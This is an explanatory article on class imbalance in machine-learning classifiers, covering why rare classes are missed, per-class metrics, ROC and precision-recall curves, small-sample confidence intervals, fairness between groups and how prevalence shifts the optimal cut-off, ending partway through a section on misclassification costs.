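# Class imbalance in classifiers: why rare classes are missed, and when that is unfair

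## What class imbalance is

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "fraudulent" or "legitimate" for a card payment. Class imbalance means that some classes have far fewer examples than others. The label with many examples is called the majority class and the label with few is called the minority class; both terms refer to labels, not to people. Classifiers that learn from imbalanced data tend to miss cases in the minority class, often while classifying a high share of all cases correctly. Google's machine-learning course describes imbalanced datasets as far more common than balanced ones. Its examples are a set of card transactions with less than 0.1% fraud and a medical dataset in which fewer than 0.01% of patients have a rare virus. When the cases are people who may be ill or whom a bank may suspect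 of fraud, the classifier's errors affect those people, so class imbalance also raises a question of fairness.

### From labelled examples to a decision

The usual way to build a classifier is to have a program learn from examples that people have already labelled. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, set out the procedure for logistic regression, one of the simplest learning methods and a building block of neural networks. Each text becomes a list of numbers, its features. In older systems an engineer chose these by hand (how many words of praise, whether the word "no" appears), while newer systems learn them. Training gives every feature a weight. Faced with a new text, the classifier multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, together with a constant b:

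z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The sum z can be any number, so the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it to a value between 0 and 1, which is used as the probability that the text belongs to the class. The sum itself is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the text belongs to the class to the probability that it doesn't. Either number can be used as the score. The classifier then decides by comparing the score with a cut-off, usually a probability of 0.5. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a film review with three positive words and two negative ones has z = 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 that the review is favourable, so the classifier labels it favourable.

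Training adjusts the weights step by step to minimise the average loss over all the training examples. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's probabilities move away from the true labels. For a single example, the standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. The loss for the film review is 0.36 if the review is favourable and 1.2 if it is hostile.

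Training minimises the average loss, in which every example counts equally, so a class with one example in a hundred supplies only one term in a hundred. *AutoTail-BSFGM* (2026), a study of Chinese scholarly texts, describes how minimising this average tends to favour the frequent classes, which can raise overall accuracy while performance on the rare ones gets worse.

### Ten thousand messages

Suppose a support service receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are urgent. The prevalence of the urgent class, meaning the share of all cases that truly belong to it, is 1%. The imbalance ratio, the number of examples in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest, is 9,900 to 100, or 99. A program that never flags anything is right about the 9,900 messages that are not urgent, so it is 99% accurate. A program that catches all 100 urgent messages but also raises 101 false alarms is 98.99%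 accurate, so anyone choosing by accuracy alone would pick the program that flags nothing.

Weiss (2001), in *how to deal with the case where one class is rare*, used the same proportions and wrote that most learning algorithms would always predict the majority class, which is probably the best available model if the goal is maximum accuracy. On that view the algorithm has worked as designed and the goal is at fault, because accuracy is a sensible goal only where a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Weiss's prediction about most algorithms is too strong where members of the rare class are easy to recognise. Jurafsky and Martin give a more extreme example, in which a company wants to find the 100 tweets about its pies among a million. A program that always answers "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate, but its recall, the share of the wanted tweets that it finds, is zero.

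The rare class is usually the one a classifier is built to find. Weiss (2012), in *Foundations of Imbalanced Learning*, claims this is true in virtually every case, and lists fraudulent transactions, telephone equipment about to fail and flawed welds as examples. Crimes, breakdowns and illnesses are departures from the normal, and people want warning of them. Misses and false alarms also seldom do equal harm. In diagnosis, a false alarm leads to a further test and some anxiety, whereas a miss can mean that a patient dies of a treatable condition. Hospitals that use software to sort patients' messages face the running example in practice, and *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients’ Message Classifications* treats high recall for urgent messages as paramount, since even a few missed cases could endanger patients. Rarity alone does not make a class important, though. Many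 collections of text have rare labels that are merely specialised, and a mistake about them does no more harm than a mistake about a common one.

### Degrees and kinds of rarity

No agreed threshold separates balanced from imbalanced data. On Weiss's rough scale, a ratio under 2 is marginal, a ratio of about 10 is modest and anything above 1,000 is extreme. *CLIMB* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 73 real tabular datasets, includes only datasets with a ratio above 2, and the highest ratio is 578. Weiss cautions that the imbalance that matters is the one in the data the classifier will meet in use. Engineers often balance a training set artificially, by discarding majority examples or duplicating minority ones, but 1% of incoming messages will still be urgent.

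The ratio is also a poor measure of difficulty. In the *CLIMB* experiments, a decision tree with no correction for imbalance was scored on macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight. It averaged 72.0 out of 100 on datasets with ratios under 5, 61.6 on those with ratios between 10 and 50, and 74.0 on the six with ratios above 50. These datasets involve different tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ratio, but it does show that a very rare class can be easy to find if its members look distinctive. When Liu and colleagues changed one factor at a time, greater imbalance did lower the scores, but swapping the labels of 10% of the minority examples with those of an equal number of other examples lowered them about as much as a 500% increase in the ratio. In the running example, that swap would produce 20 wrong labels among 10,000.

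The most important thing the ratio leaves out is the number of examples. Weiss compares a dataset of 10,000 positive and 1,000,000 negative examples with one of 10 positive and 1,000 negative. The proportions are identical, but the problems are quite different. A class is relatively rare if it is a small share of the data, and absolutely rare if it has few examples in total. A classifier can learn a great deal about fraud from 10,000 examples of it, however many honest payments surround them, but not from ten. How few examples count as absolute rarity depends on the task, since a class whose members all look alike needs fewer examples than a varied one.

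The two often occur together. *Large Language Models, Encoder Architectures and Hybrid Approaches for Patent Classification* (2026) describes a set of US patents in which the most common label outnumbers the rarest by more than a thousand to one, and the rarest labels have fewer than ten training examples each. Absolute rarity harms testing as well as training. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* used a set of medical cases that reflected how often each level of urgency occurs in real life, so it included only two emergencies. On a single pass through two cases, a model can score only 0, 50 or 100%. The support service is only slightly better off. If it keeps a quarter of its messages for testing, 25 of them will be urgent, and each of those moves the measured recall by four percentage points.

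### Rare cases inside a class

Imbalance can also occur inside a single class, which researchers call within-class imbalance. Weiss gives the example of a medical dataset that labels patients "sick" or "healthy". Most of the sick patients have something common, such as a cold, but a handful have botulism. Botulism has no label of its own, so counting labels doesn't show that it is rare, yet the few patients who have it may look nothing like the rest of their class. In the support service, 80 of the 100 urgent messages might report an outage, 17 a stolen account and 3 a device that has caught fire. A classifier could miss every fire and still find 97% of the urgent messages. The majority class can also contain rare cases, which are hard to learn too.

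According to *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025), Jo and Japkowicz argued that imbalance between classes is harmful only because it breaks the minority class into small scattered clusters, each with too few examples to learn from. On their account, balancing the class totals will not always help. There has been little research on this, and the same paper calls the importance of within-class imbalance an open question.

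### A rare class and a small group

A class is what the classifier predicts, while a group is a set of people who share a trait, such as sex, age or language, whatever label they receive. The urgent messages are a rare class, and any customer may send one. Customers who write in Welsh could be a small group, also sending 100 of the 10,000 messages. Most of their messages are routine, and the classifier isn't meant to identify who writes in Welsh. Balancing "urgent" against "not urgent" would not specifically improve how well the classifier handles Welsh. *Change is Hard* (2023) defines class imbalance and imbalance in an attribute, such as a personal trait, as separate problems with separate effects on a model.

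The two meet where a member of the small group belongs to the rare class. If urgency is as common among Welsh writers as among everyone else, the service has one urgent message in Welsh to learn from. A combination can even be rare when neither of its parts is. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the figures for a well-known collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to predict hair colour: 44% of the pictures show women who are not blond, 14% blond women, 41% men who are not blond and 1% blond men. Men make up 42% of the collection and blond people 15%, so a check of either total would raise no alarm about the blond men. (Machine-learning papers, this one included, often use "group" for such a combination of label and trait, which is one source of the confusion between the two ideas.)

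### Twenty-six datasets

The best-known early measurement of the effects of imbalance comes from Weiss and Provost (2003), in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*. They mainly wanted to know which mix of classes a company should obtain when each training example costs money. First, they recorded how classifiers behaved on 26 two-class datasets left in their natural proportions, with minority classes that made up 3.9% to 49.9% of the examples. The classifiers were decision trees, which use a series of questions to sort cases into groups called leaves, and give each leaf the most common label among its training examples.

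In all 26 datasets, the trees misclassified minority examples more often than majority examples, with average error rates of 41.4% and 10.1%. The most imbalanced task was to pick out the letter "a" from 20,000 letters. The tree misclassified 41.5% of the a's and 1.2% of the other letters, so the a's, which were 3.9% of the examples, accounted for 58.3% of the errors.

Weiss later grouped the same results by imbalance ratio and reported that, for ratios between 5:1 and 10:1, the minority class's error rate was more than ten times the majority's. Only five datasets fall in that range, and their multiples average about 11 but run from 1.2, for a dataset on types of forest cover, to 24, for one on handwritten digits. To compare many mixes of classes at equal size, Weiss and Provost cut each training set down to the number of minority examples available for training, which left the letter task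 with roughly 585 examples, only about 23 of them a's. The results therefore don't separate the effect of a class being rare relative to the other from the effect of having few examples of it. The multiple of ten is a historical finding about small decision trees and can't be assumed to hold for a modern system.

More recent tests still find that imbalance hurts classifiers, but the size of the effect is less consistent. Liu and Luo (2026), in *Tabular Imbalanced Learning*, tested XGBoost, a much stronger method that combines many decision trees. On 34 two-class datasets, it averaged 60.9 on macro-F1 without any correction for imbalance, compared with 73.9 for the best of more than 40 corrective methods. On 23 datasets with several classes, the gap was much smaller, at 74.6 compared with 75.8. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) found a severe effect in some models that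 label the points of a network. At an imbalance ratio of 10, the methods that used only the pattern of links found almost none of the minority class on two standard datasets, though they did far better on the majority.

Weiss and Provost offered two kinds of explanation for why a classifier misses minority examples. The first is that a classifier trained for accuracy does best by favouring the common class whenever the evidence is weak, which in practice sets the cut-off too high for most members of the rare class to reach. The second is that a small class supplies few training examples, and some of its varieties may be missing altogether, so the classifier learns a faulty picture of the class. In a support service, for example, a classifier may score urgent messages well above routine ones but still below the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off will then recover them. If the classifier has never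 learned to tell the two apart, a lower cut-off will mostly bring in false alarms.

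## Measuring error class by class

Suppose the support service now has a working classifier that finds 60 of the 100 urgent messages and raises 140 false alarms. Sorting all 10,000 messages by true class and predicted class gives four counts. Researchers call the table of these counts a confusion matrix.

| | Flagged as urgent | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly urgent | 60 | 40 | 100 |
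| Not urgent | 140 | 9,760 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The 60 are true positives, the 40 false negatives (misses), the 140 false positives (false alarms) and the 9,760 true negatives. Every measure of a classifier at a fixed cut-off is calculated from these four counts. Most disputes over which measure to use are about how much weight a measure gives each count, and whether it leaves one out.

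### From four counts to one score

Recall (top row) is the share of urgent messages that the classifier finds, 60 of 100, or 60%. Precision (first column) is the share of flagged messages that are urgent, 60 of 200, or 30%. The false positive rate is the share of routine messages that the classifier wrongly flags, 140 of 9,900, or 1.4%. Medical papers usually give its complement, specificity, which is 98.6% here.

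Recall and precision matter to different people. A customer who has just reported a fire depends on recall. A staff member who opens a flagged message doesn't yet know whether it is urgent, and precision is the chance that it is. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) calls precision more clinically relevant because a doctor sees the model's answer before the patient's outcome.

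Unlike recall, precision depends on prevalence. On a test set of 5,000 urgent and 5,000 routine messages, a classifier with the same recall and false positive rate would find 3,000 urgent messages and raise about 71 false alarms, for a precision of 98%. A team that tested on balanced data would expect nearly every flag to be right, but in use seven in ten would be wrong. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, points out that we can roughly forecast precision at a new prevalence if we know the recall for every class, but we can't forecast recall from old precision figures. The forecast assumes that the messages within each class stay much the same.

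Accuracy is 9,820 out of 10,000, or 98.2%, which is worse than the 99% from never flagging anything. Weiss explains the result by treating accuracy as an average of the accuracies on each class, weighted by class size. Here, the 60% accuracy on urgent messages has a weight of 1%, and the 98.6% accuracy on the other messages has a weight of 99%. If recall on urgent messages fell to zero, overall accuracy would drop by only 0.6 percentage points.

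Three other scores try to do better. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × 0.30 × 0.60 / (0.30 + 0.60) = 0.40

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so nobody can get a good F1 by flagging everything. That would give a recall of 100%, a precision of 1% and an F1 of 0.02. A variant called F2 puts more weight on recall, and comes to 0.50 for the classifier. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the recall on each class, (60% + 98.6%) / 2, or about 0.79. The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the classifier's answers and the true labels. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing, and uses all four counts:

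(60 × 9,760 − 140 × 40) / √(200 × 100 × 9,900 × 9,800) = 0.42

The next table compares the classifier with a program that never flags a message and another that flags many messages, finding 70 urgent ones but also raising 1,130 false alarms.

| Measure | The classifier | Never flags | Flags freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 99.0% | 88.4% |
| Recall | 60% | 0% | 70% |
| Precision | 30% | undefined | 5.8% |
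| F1, urgent class | 0.40 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.42 | undefined | 0.18 |

The classifier and the program that flags freely have the same balanced accuracy. Each class supplies half of the score whatever its size, so finding one more urgent message raises the score as much as avoiding 99 false alarms. That ratio may be reasonable if the message reports a fire but absurd if it reports a lost password. Under plain accuracy, the ratio is one to one. Nobody at the service chose either ratio, since both follow from the formula and the class sizes.

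F1 also has a hidden drawback. Van Calster and colleagues tested 32 measures against two criteria, and F1 was the only one to fail both. A measure should on average give its best score to a model whose probabilities are correct, and it should either describe statistical performance alone or properly account for the consequences of errors. Their example is a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, tested on 894 women. Its probabilities were too low, and there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. Correcting the probabilities raised sensitivity but made F1, accuracy and the Matthews correlation markedly worse, so a team choosing by F1 would have kept the worse probabilities. F1 is still a useful summary of precision and recall where nobody has agreed how to weigh the different errors, but a report that gives F1 should always give precision and recall as well.

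Opitz quotes Chicco and Jurman's view that all scientific communities should prefer the Matthews correlation, but shows that an extra error can sometimes raise the score. One advantage of the measure is that prevalence does not affect its average for random guessing. When Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, scored random answers at ratios from 99:1 to 1:99, that average stayed the same, while F1 rose and fell with prevalence. Readers need to check the scale, because Hermary and colleagues rescale the measure to run from 0 to 1, which would turn the classifier's 0.42 into 0.71.

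### Averages over classes

Text classifiers often have dozens of labels, and papers tend to average the results into one number. There are three common ways to do this.

Micro-averaging adds up the counts for all classes, then computes precision, recall and F1 from the totals. When each text gets exactly one label, every mistake is a miss for one class and a false alarm for another, so micro-precision, micro-recall and micro-F1 all equal accuracy, as Opitz proves. A micro-F1 of 0.982 for the support service therefore means that its accuracy is also 0.982.

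Macro-averaging takes the plain mean of the per-class scores. F1 is 0.99 for the routine messages and 0.40 for the urgent ones, so the easy routine class raises macro-F1 to about 0.70, well above the urgent-class score that matters. A classifier that never flags anything has a macro-F1 of 0.497, so when one of two classes is very rare, the useful part of the scale starts at about 0.5.

Weighted F1 also averages the class scores, but it weights each by class size, so the largest classes dominate it, as they do accuracy. It is 0.98495 for the classifier and 0.98503 for the program that never flags, so the useless program scores slightly higher. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy.

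The name macro-F1 also refers to two different measures. Some researchers average the F1 scores of the classes, while others average precision and recall across the classes first and then take the harmonic mean. For the support service the results are close, at 0.70 and 0.71. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) proves that the gap can reach 0.5 and that the two formulas can rank classifiers differently. Opitz reports that a team in a 2023 competition developed its system without knowing that the organisers used the other formula. Of 42 competition papers that Opitz checked, fewer than a quarter printed a formula and about one in nine gave a sensible argument for its choice of measure.

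Even a clearly defined macro-average doesn't show how much results vary between classes. In a 2017 contest to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral, the organisers ranked 37 systems by average recall. One of the two joint winners had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2% on the three classes, an average of 68.1%. The system in fifth place averaged 66.9%, but its recalls were 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%, making it the better choice for anyone concerned about the worst-served class.

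### A crisis helpline in Lebanon

Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, show what these averages can conceal when the rare class is a caller in danger. They worked with Embrace, which runs Lebanon's only suicide-prevention helpline. Software at the helpline transcribed calls lasting five to ten minutes and removed names, so no recording left the building. During each call, an operator went through a standard questionnaire on suicidal thoughts, and the researchers took their labels from the answers. Of 987 transcripts, 383 had usable labels.

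The researchers asked two yes-or-no questions about the calls. A call was "at risk" if the caller wished to be dead or had general thoughts of suicide. It was "high risk" if the caller had a method, an intent or a plan. The at-risk question had 373 calls, 75 of them kept for testing, and about 52% were positive. The high-risk question had 297 calls, 60 of them kept for testing, and 30% were positive. They fine-tuned five large language models on the Arabic text and again on an English translation, along with six smaller language models of an older type.

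After a short round of training, the smallest of the large language models answered "no" to every high-risk question in Arabic. It missed all 18 high-risk calls in the test set, yet its accuracy was 70% and its macro-F1 was 41.18%. The "no" class has 42 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, so its F1 is 2 × 42 / (2 × 42 + 18), or 82.35%. The "yes" class has an F1 of zero, so the average of the two is 41.18%. A model with 70 billion parameters gave the same 60 answers before any fine-tuning.

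On the at-risk question, some of the older models made the opposite error and flagged nearly everyone. Their recall was between 97% and 100%, and their macro-F1 was between 33.63 and 37.22. Ma and colleagues conclude that macro-F1 alone doesn't show whether a model detects nobody or flags every caller.

The two failures occurred on different questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the missing scores can be calculated. On the at-risk question, answering "yes" every time scores 34.21, and answering "no" every time would score nearly the same, 32.43. On the high-risk question, answering "no" every time scores 41.18, while answering "yes" every time would score only 23.08. A model that misses every high-risk caller therefore gets a higher macro-F1 on that question than one that refers every caller to a supervisor. Ma and colleagues consider missed callers the worse error, because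 a needless review takes a supervisor a few minutes, while missing a high-risk caller may do far more harm.

The best models did much better than this. A general-purpose model working on the English translations found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls and raised 6 false alarms among the other 42. The best model on the Arabic text found 12 and raised 3 false alarms.

### How much eighteen calls can prove

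A recall of 16 out of 18 is 88.9%, but every call in that test is worth 5.6 percentage points. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook version takes the observed share p among n cases and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 16 out of 18 it runs from 74% to 103%, which is impossible. For the model that found none of the 18 it has no width at all, as if a recall of zero were certain. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns of this collapse and recommends the Wilson interval instead, which Ma and colleagues also used. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

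(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval for 16 out of 18 is 67% to 97%, and for none out of 18 it is 0% to 18%. The interval isn't centred on the observed share, which helps keep it from shrinking to zero width or running past 100%, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains. In tests on small samples of yes-or-no results, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Wilson interval and the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian alternative, performed best.

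The helpline's best model may therefore miss anywhere from one in thirty high-risk callers to one in three. The results also don't settle whether translation helped. The Arabic model's interval is 44% to 84%, which overlaps heavily with the English model's. Testing both models on the same 18 calls allows a sharper comparison, but even if the English model found all 12 calls that the Arabic model found and 4 more, the difference could still be due to chance. If the models were equally good, each of those 4 calls would be equally likely to be found by either one, and the same model would find all 4 one time in eight.

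The support service has more data, but only 100 of its 10,000 messages are urgent. Finding 60 of those 100 gives an interval of 50% to 69% for recall, while the interval for the false positive rate, measured on the other 9,900 messages, is 1.2% to 1.7%. If the service tested on only a quarter of its messages and found 15 of 25 urgent ones, the interval for recall would be 41% to 77%. To estimate a recall of about 60% to within five percentage points either way, it would need roughly 370 urgent messages. At a prevalence of 1%, someone would have to label about 37,000 messages to collect them.

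These intervals account only for chance in which cases end up in the test set, not for errors in the labels or differences between the test cases and those the classifier will be used on later. The helpline's labels were its operators' own judgements, and the sample included no calls longer than ten minutes.

### ROC and precision-recall curves

Every measure so far depends on a single cut-off score. In the helpline study, a mid-sized model working on Arabic ranked the calls well but found only 8 of the 18 high-risk ones, because its cut-off was in the wrong place. Pairing each of the 18 with each of the 42 other calls makes 756 pairs, and the high-risk call had the higher score in about 88% of them.

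That 88% is the area under the model's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves from the highest score to the lowest. The support service's classifier gives one point, with a false positive rate of 1.4% and a recall of 60%. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen member of the class gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking.

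A precision-recall curve uses the same moving cut-off but plots precision against recall. Random guessing gives an area under the curve equal to the prevalence, so the baseline is 0.01 for the support service and 0.30 for the high-risk calls. Hermary and colleagues describe a common image test in which 90% of the test pictures count as anomalies, so guessing gives an area of 0.90.

Guessing scores differently on the ROC and precision-recall areas, and overlooking this leads to mistakes. In the helpline study, one older model had a ROC area of 75% and a precision-recall area of 47% on the high-risk calls. Much of that gap arises because guessing would score 50% on the first and 30% on the second. Ma and colleagues took the gap as a sign that the model ranks acceptably but decides poorly. However, both areas are calculated from the ranking alone and don't depend on the model's decisions.

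### Which curve suits a rare class

Many researchers hold that the precision-recall curve is the right one for imbalanced data. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) make the case for it in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated a classifier on 1,000 positives, first with 1,000 negatives and then with 10,000. At one point on the ROC curve, the classifier finds 500 positives in both cases, but raises 160 false alarms in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced. Precision falls from about 76% to 24%, while the ROC curve stays the same.

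They also re-tested five programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate other genes. One test set, from a worm, had 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. RNAmicro had the best ROC area, 0.886, but a precision-recall area of only 0.054. MiRFinder had the best precision-recall area, 0.106, but a lower ROC area, 0.772. This reversal matters to a laboratory that can check only the highest-ranked candidates.

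*VAE-Inf* (2026) still cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the view that the ROC area can mislead under severe imbalance. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the ROC area because a small false positive rate can still mean many false alarms. It also rejects the precision-recall area, because the paper's goal is to find as many positives as possible while keeping the share of false flags under a limit.

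Defenders of the ROC curve accept this arithmetic but deny that it discredits the curve. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated classifiers of fixed skill on data with 50%, 10% and 1% positives. As positives became rarer, the ROC area held steady while the precision-recall area dropped sharply, even though the classifiers were no worse at telling the classes apart. The researchers argue that the ROC curve is not misleading, because anyone who knows the prevalence can compute precision from any point on it. But the precision-recall area depends on both the classifier's skill and the dataset's class balance, and subtracting the prevalence or dividing by it does not separate the two. Van Calster and colleagues also see no grounds for calling the ROC area misleading when events are rare.

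For users who care only about the top of the ranking, Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring the ROC area up to a limited false positive rate, such as 10%. Van Calster and colleagues object that such limits are not based on the consequences of a decision. At the support service, for example, a rate of 10% would mean 990 false alarms in the search for 100 urgent messages.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, base an argument about people on a difference between the two areas. In general, the precision-recall area gives more credit for correcting mistakes near the top of the ranking. Suppose that the top message in the support service's ranking is routine and the next is urgent. Swapping them raises precision at that urgent message from a half to one, which adds 0.005 to the precision-recall area (computed, as usual, by averaging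 precision over the 100 urgent messages). If the 80th urgent message is in 1,001st place, just below a routine one, swapping those two adds less than a millionth. Both swaps add the same amount to the ROC area, because each corrects one pair out of 990,000.

If the class is more common in one group than in another, members of the first group will tend to fill the top of the ranking. McDermott and colleagues prove that the correction that most increases the precision-recall area will almost certainly be within the higher-prevalence group, provided that the scores are calibrated for the lower-prevalence group and its prevalence is close enough to zero. In a simulation with prevalences of 5% and 1%, choosing models by this area helped the 5% group far more, and in one version the ranking within the 1% group got worse. Choosing by ROC area improved the results for both groups together.

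The evidence from real data is weaker. The researchers trained models on four well-known datasets and compared groups by sex and by race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. The bias towards the higher-prevalence group increased with the difference in prevalence (a rank correlation of 0.905), but no dataset came near the fivefold difference in the simulation. The proof also assumes perfect calibration for one group, which real models rarely achieve. Choosing between models by precision-recall area therefore risks favouring the higher-prevalence group where prevalences differ widely, though the usual size of this effect is unknown. Reporting the area without using it to choose a model does not carry this risk.

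McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area for comparing models when nobody yet knows how people will use them, when misses do serious harm, or when several groups must share a benefit. They keep the precision-recall area for tasks such as picking a few molecules for expensive trials, where each false alarm wastes money and fairness between groups isn't an issue. This division seems sensible, but the ROC area doesn't indicate workload, as RNAmicro's area of 0.886 shows. A team that relies on it still has to state the precision it expects at its chosen cut-off and at the prevalence it will meet in use.

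### What a per-class report should contain

The confusion matrix, in counts, is the most useful thing a report can print, because readers can compute nearly everything else from it. With many classes, a table of each class's number of test examples, recall and precision can take its place. Recall and precision need uncertainty intervals, and any average needs its formula and the score a trivial classifier would get. When there are too many classes to list, Opitz suggests also reporting the spread across classes.

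The report should also state the cut-off, who chose it and why, and the prevalence in the test data alongside the prevalence expected in use. Ma and colleagues add that helpline staff should know before launch how many extra reviews to expect each week. The support service should expect 200 flagged messages in every 10,000, and 140 of those reviews will be unnecessary. If the cases are people, readers will want the same counts for each group.

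For medical models, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) recommends reporting the ROC area, a plot of how the predicted probabilities are distributed within each class, a calibration plot, and net benefit, a measure of usefulness. A calibration plot compares the predicted probabilities with what happened. It matters because dividing every probability by 100 would leave the ROC area unchanged, even though hardly any case would then reach the cut-off.

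Net benefit makes the relative harm of different errors explicit. It is the number of true positives minus the weighted number of false positives, divided by the number of cases, where the weight reflects the harm of a false positive. If the support service would accept up to nine false alarms to catch one urgent message, each false alarm has a weight of one ninth. Before dividing by the number of cases, the classifier's 60 finds and 140 false alarms then give 60 − 140/9, or about 44, equivalent to catching 44 urgent messages with no false alarms. Never flagging scores zero, and flagging everything scores 100 − 9,900/9, or −1,000. With a weight of one, the classifier scores 60 − 140, or −80, which corresponds to the 0.8 of a percentage point by which its accuracy falls short of never flagging. The classifier is better than never flagging if catching an urgent message justifies more than about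 two and a third false alarms.

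## How rarity moves the cut-off

A support service could have a classifier that gives every message its exact probability of being urgent, so that one in five of the messages it scores at 20% is urgent. No learning method could predict urgency better from the same information. But if the service sets the cut-off to maximize the number of correct decisions, the classifier can still miss most of the urgent messages because they are rare.

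### Prior odds and evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a message with content x is urgent:

P(urgent | x) = P(x | urgent) × P(urgent) / P(x)

P(urgent) is the prevalence, also called the prior probability because it applies before anyone has read the message. P(x | urgent) is the likelihood, meaning how often urgent messages have this content. The same rule holds for routine messages, and dividing one equation by the other removes P(x):

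P(urgent | x) / P(routine | x) = [P(urgent) / P(routine)] × [P(x | urgent) / P(x | routine)]

The left side is the odds that the message is urgent. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds = log prior odds + log-likelihood ratio

The log-likelihood ratio measures the evidence in the message and doesn't depend on how common urgent messages are. The log prior odds are the same for every message. If prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, the prior odds fall from 1 to 1/99, and the log-odds of every message fall by 4.6 (using natural logarithms). To reach a probability of 0.5, or log-odds of zero, a message's content must now be 99 times as common among urgent messages as among routine ones.

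*How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) gives an example from software that identifies the language of a text. A text is a hundred times as likely under the model of a rare language as under the model of English, but the classifier labels it English because its prior for English is so much higher. If the training data had 10,000 English texts for each one in the rare language, the odds would be 100 to 1 in favour of English.

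### Two overlapping curves

Suppose a score x sums up the evidence in each message. Among urgent messages, the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean +1 and variance 1. Among the rest, the mean is −1 and the variance is also 1. The height of each curve is proportional to e raised to the power −(x − mean)²/2, so the log-likelihood ratio is:

(x + 1)²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = 2x

The log-odds are therefore 2x plus the log prior odds. Accuracy is highest when the service flags every message whose log-odds are above zero, which puts the cut-off at half the logarithm of the imbalance ratio.

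| Prevalence | Log prior odds | Best cut-off for accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Probability at a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 84% | 15.9% | 88% |
| 10% | −2.20 | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 45% |
| 1% | −4.60 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 7% |

At 1% prevalence, the cut-off is 1.3 standard deviations above the average urgent message. Scores are normally distributed, so only about 10% of urgent messages lie above it. The evidence in each message hasn't changed, and neither has the ranking, since the area under the ROC curve is 92% in all three rows. Urgent messages are missed because, as the last column shows, a message with a score of 1, the average for urgent messages, has only a 7% chance of being urgent at this prevalence. That figure is correct. Routine messages seldom score so high, but there are so many of them that they make up 93% of the messages with that score.

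Out of 10,000 messages at 1% prevalence, the most accurate cut-off finds about 10 of the 100 urgent ones and raises 5 false alarms. That makes 95 errors, hardly better than the 100 from never flagging anything. Returning the cut-off to zero restores recall to 84% but causes about 1,570 false alarms, so precision falls to 5%.

The size of the loss depends on how much the two curves overlap. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, give a formula that covers the example. If the means are Δ standard deviations apart and the imbalance ratio is η, the most accurate cut-off gives

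recall = Φ(Δ/2 − log η / Δ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The example has Δ = 2. At the same ratio of 99, recall would be 80% with Δ = 4 and about two in 100,000 with Δ = 1.

Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué sort imbalance into four regimes, from "normal" to "catastrophic", but the last label is misleading. With Δ = 2, the catastrophic regime starts at a ratio of about 7.4, where their formula gives a recall of 50%. Recall falls gradually beyond that ratio, because a few cases in the tail of a normal curve always carry enough evidence to outweigh the prior. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué say instead that the classifier assigns every case to the majority class. By their formulas, the total error rate in the example also falls as imbalance grows, from 15.9% at 50% prevalence to 7.0% at 10% and 0.95% at 1%, although they describe it as rising.

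### What a miss costs

Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose instead that a miss does C times as much harm as a false alarm, and that a message has probability p of being urgent. Leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p × C. Flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Flagging is the better choice when p × C is larger than 1 − p, or:

p > 1/(1 + C)

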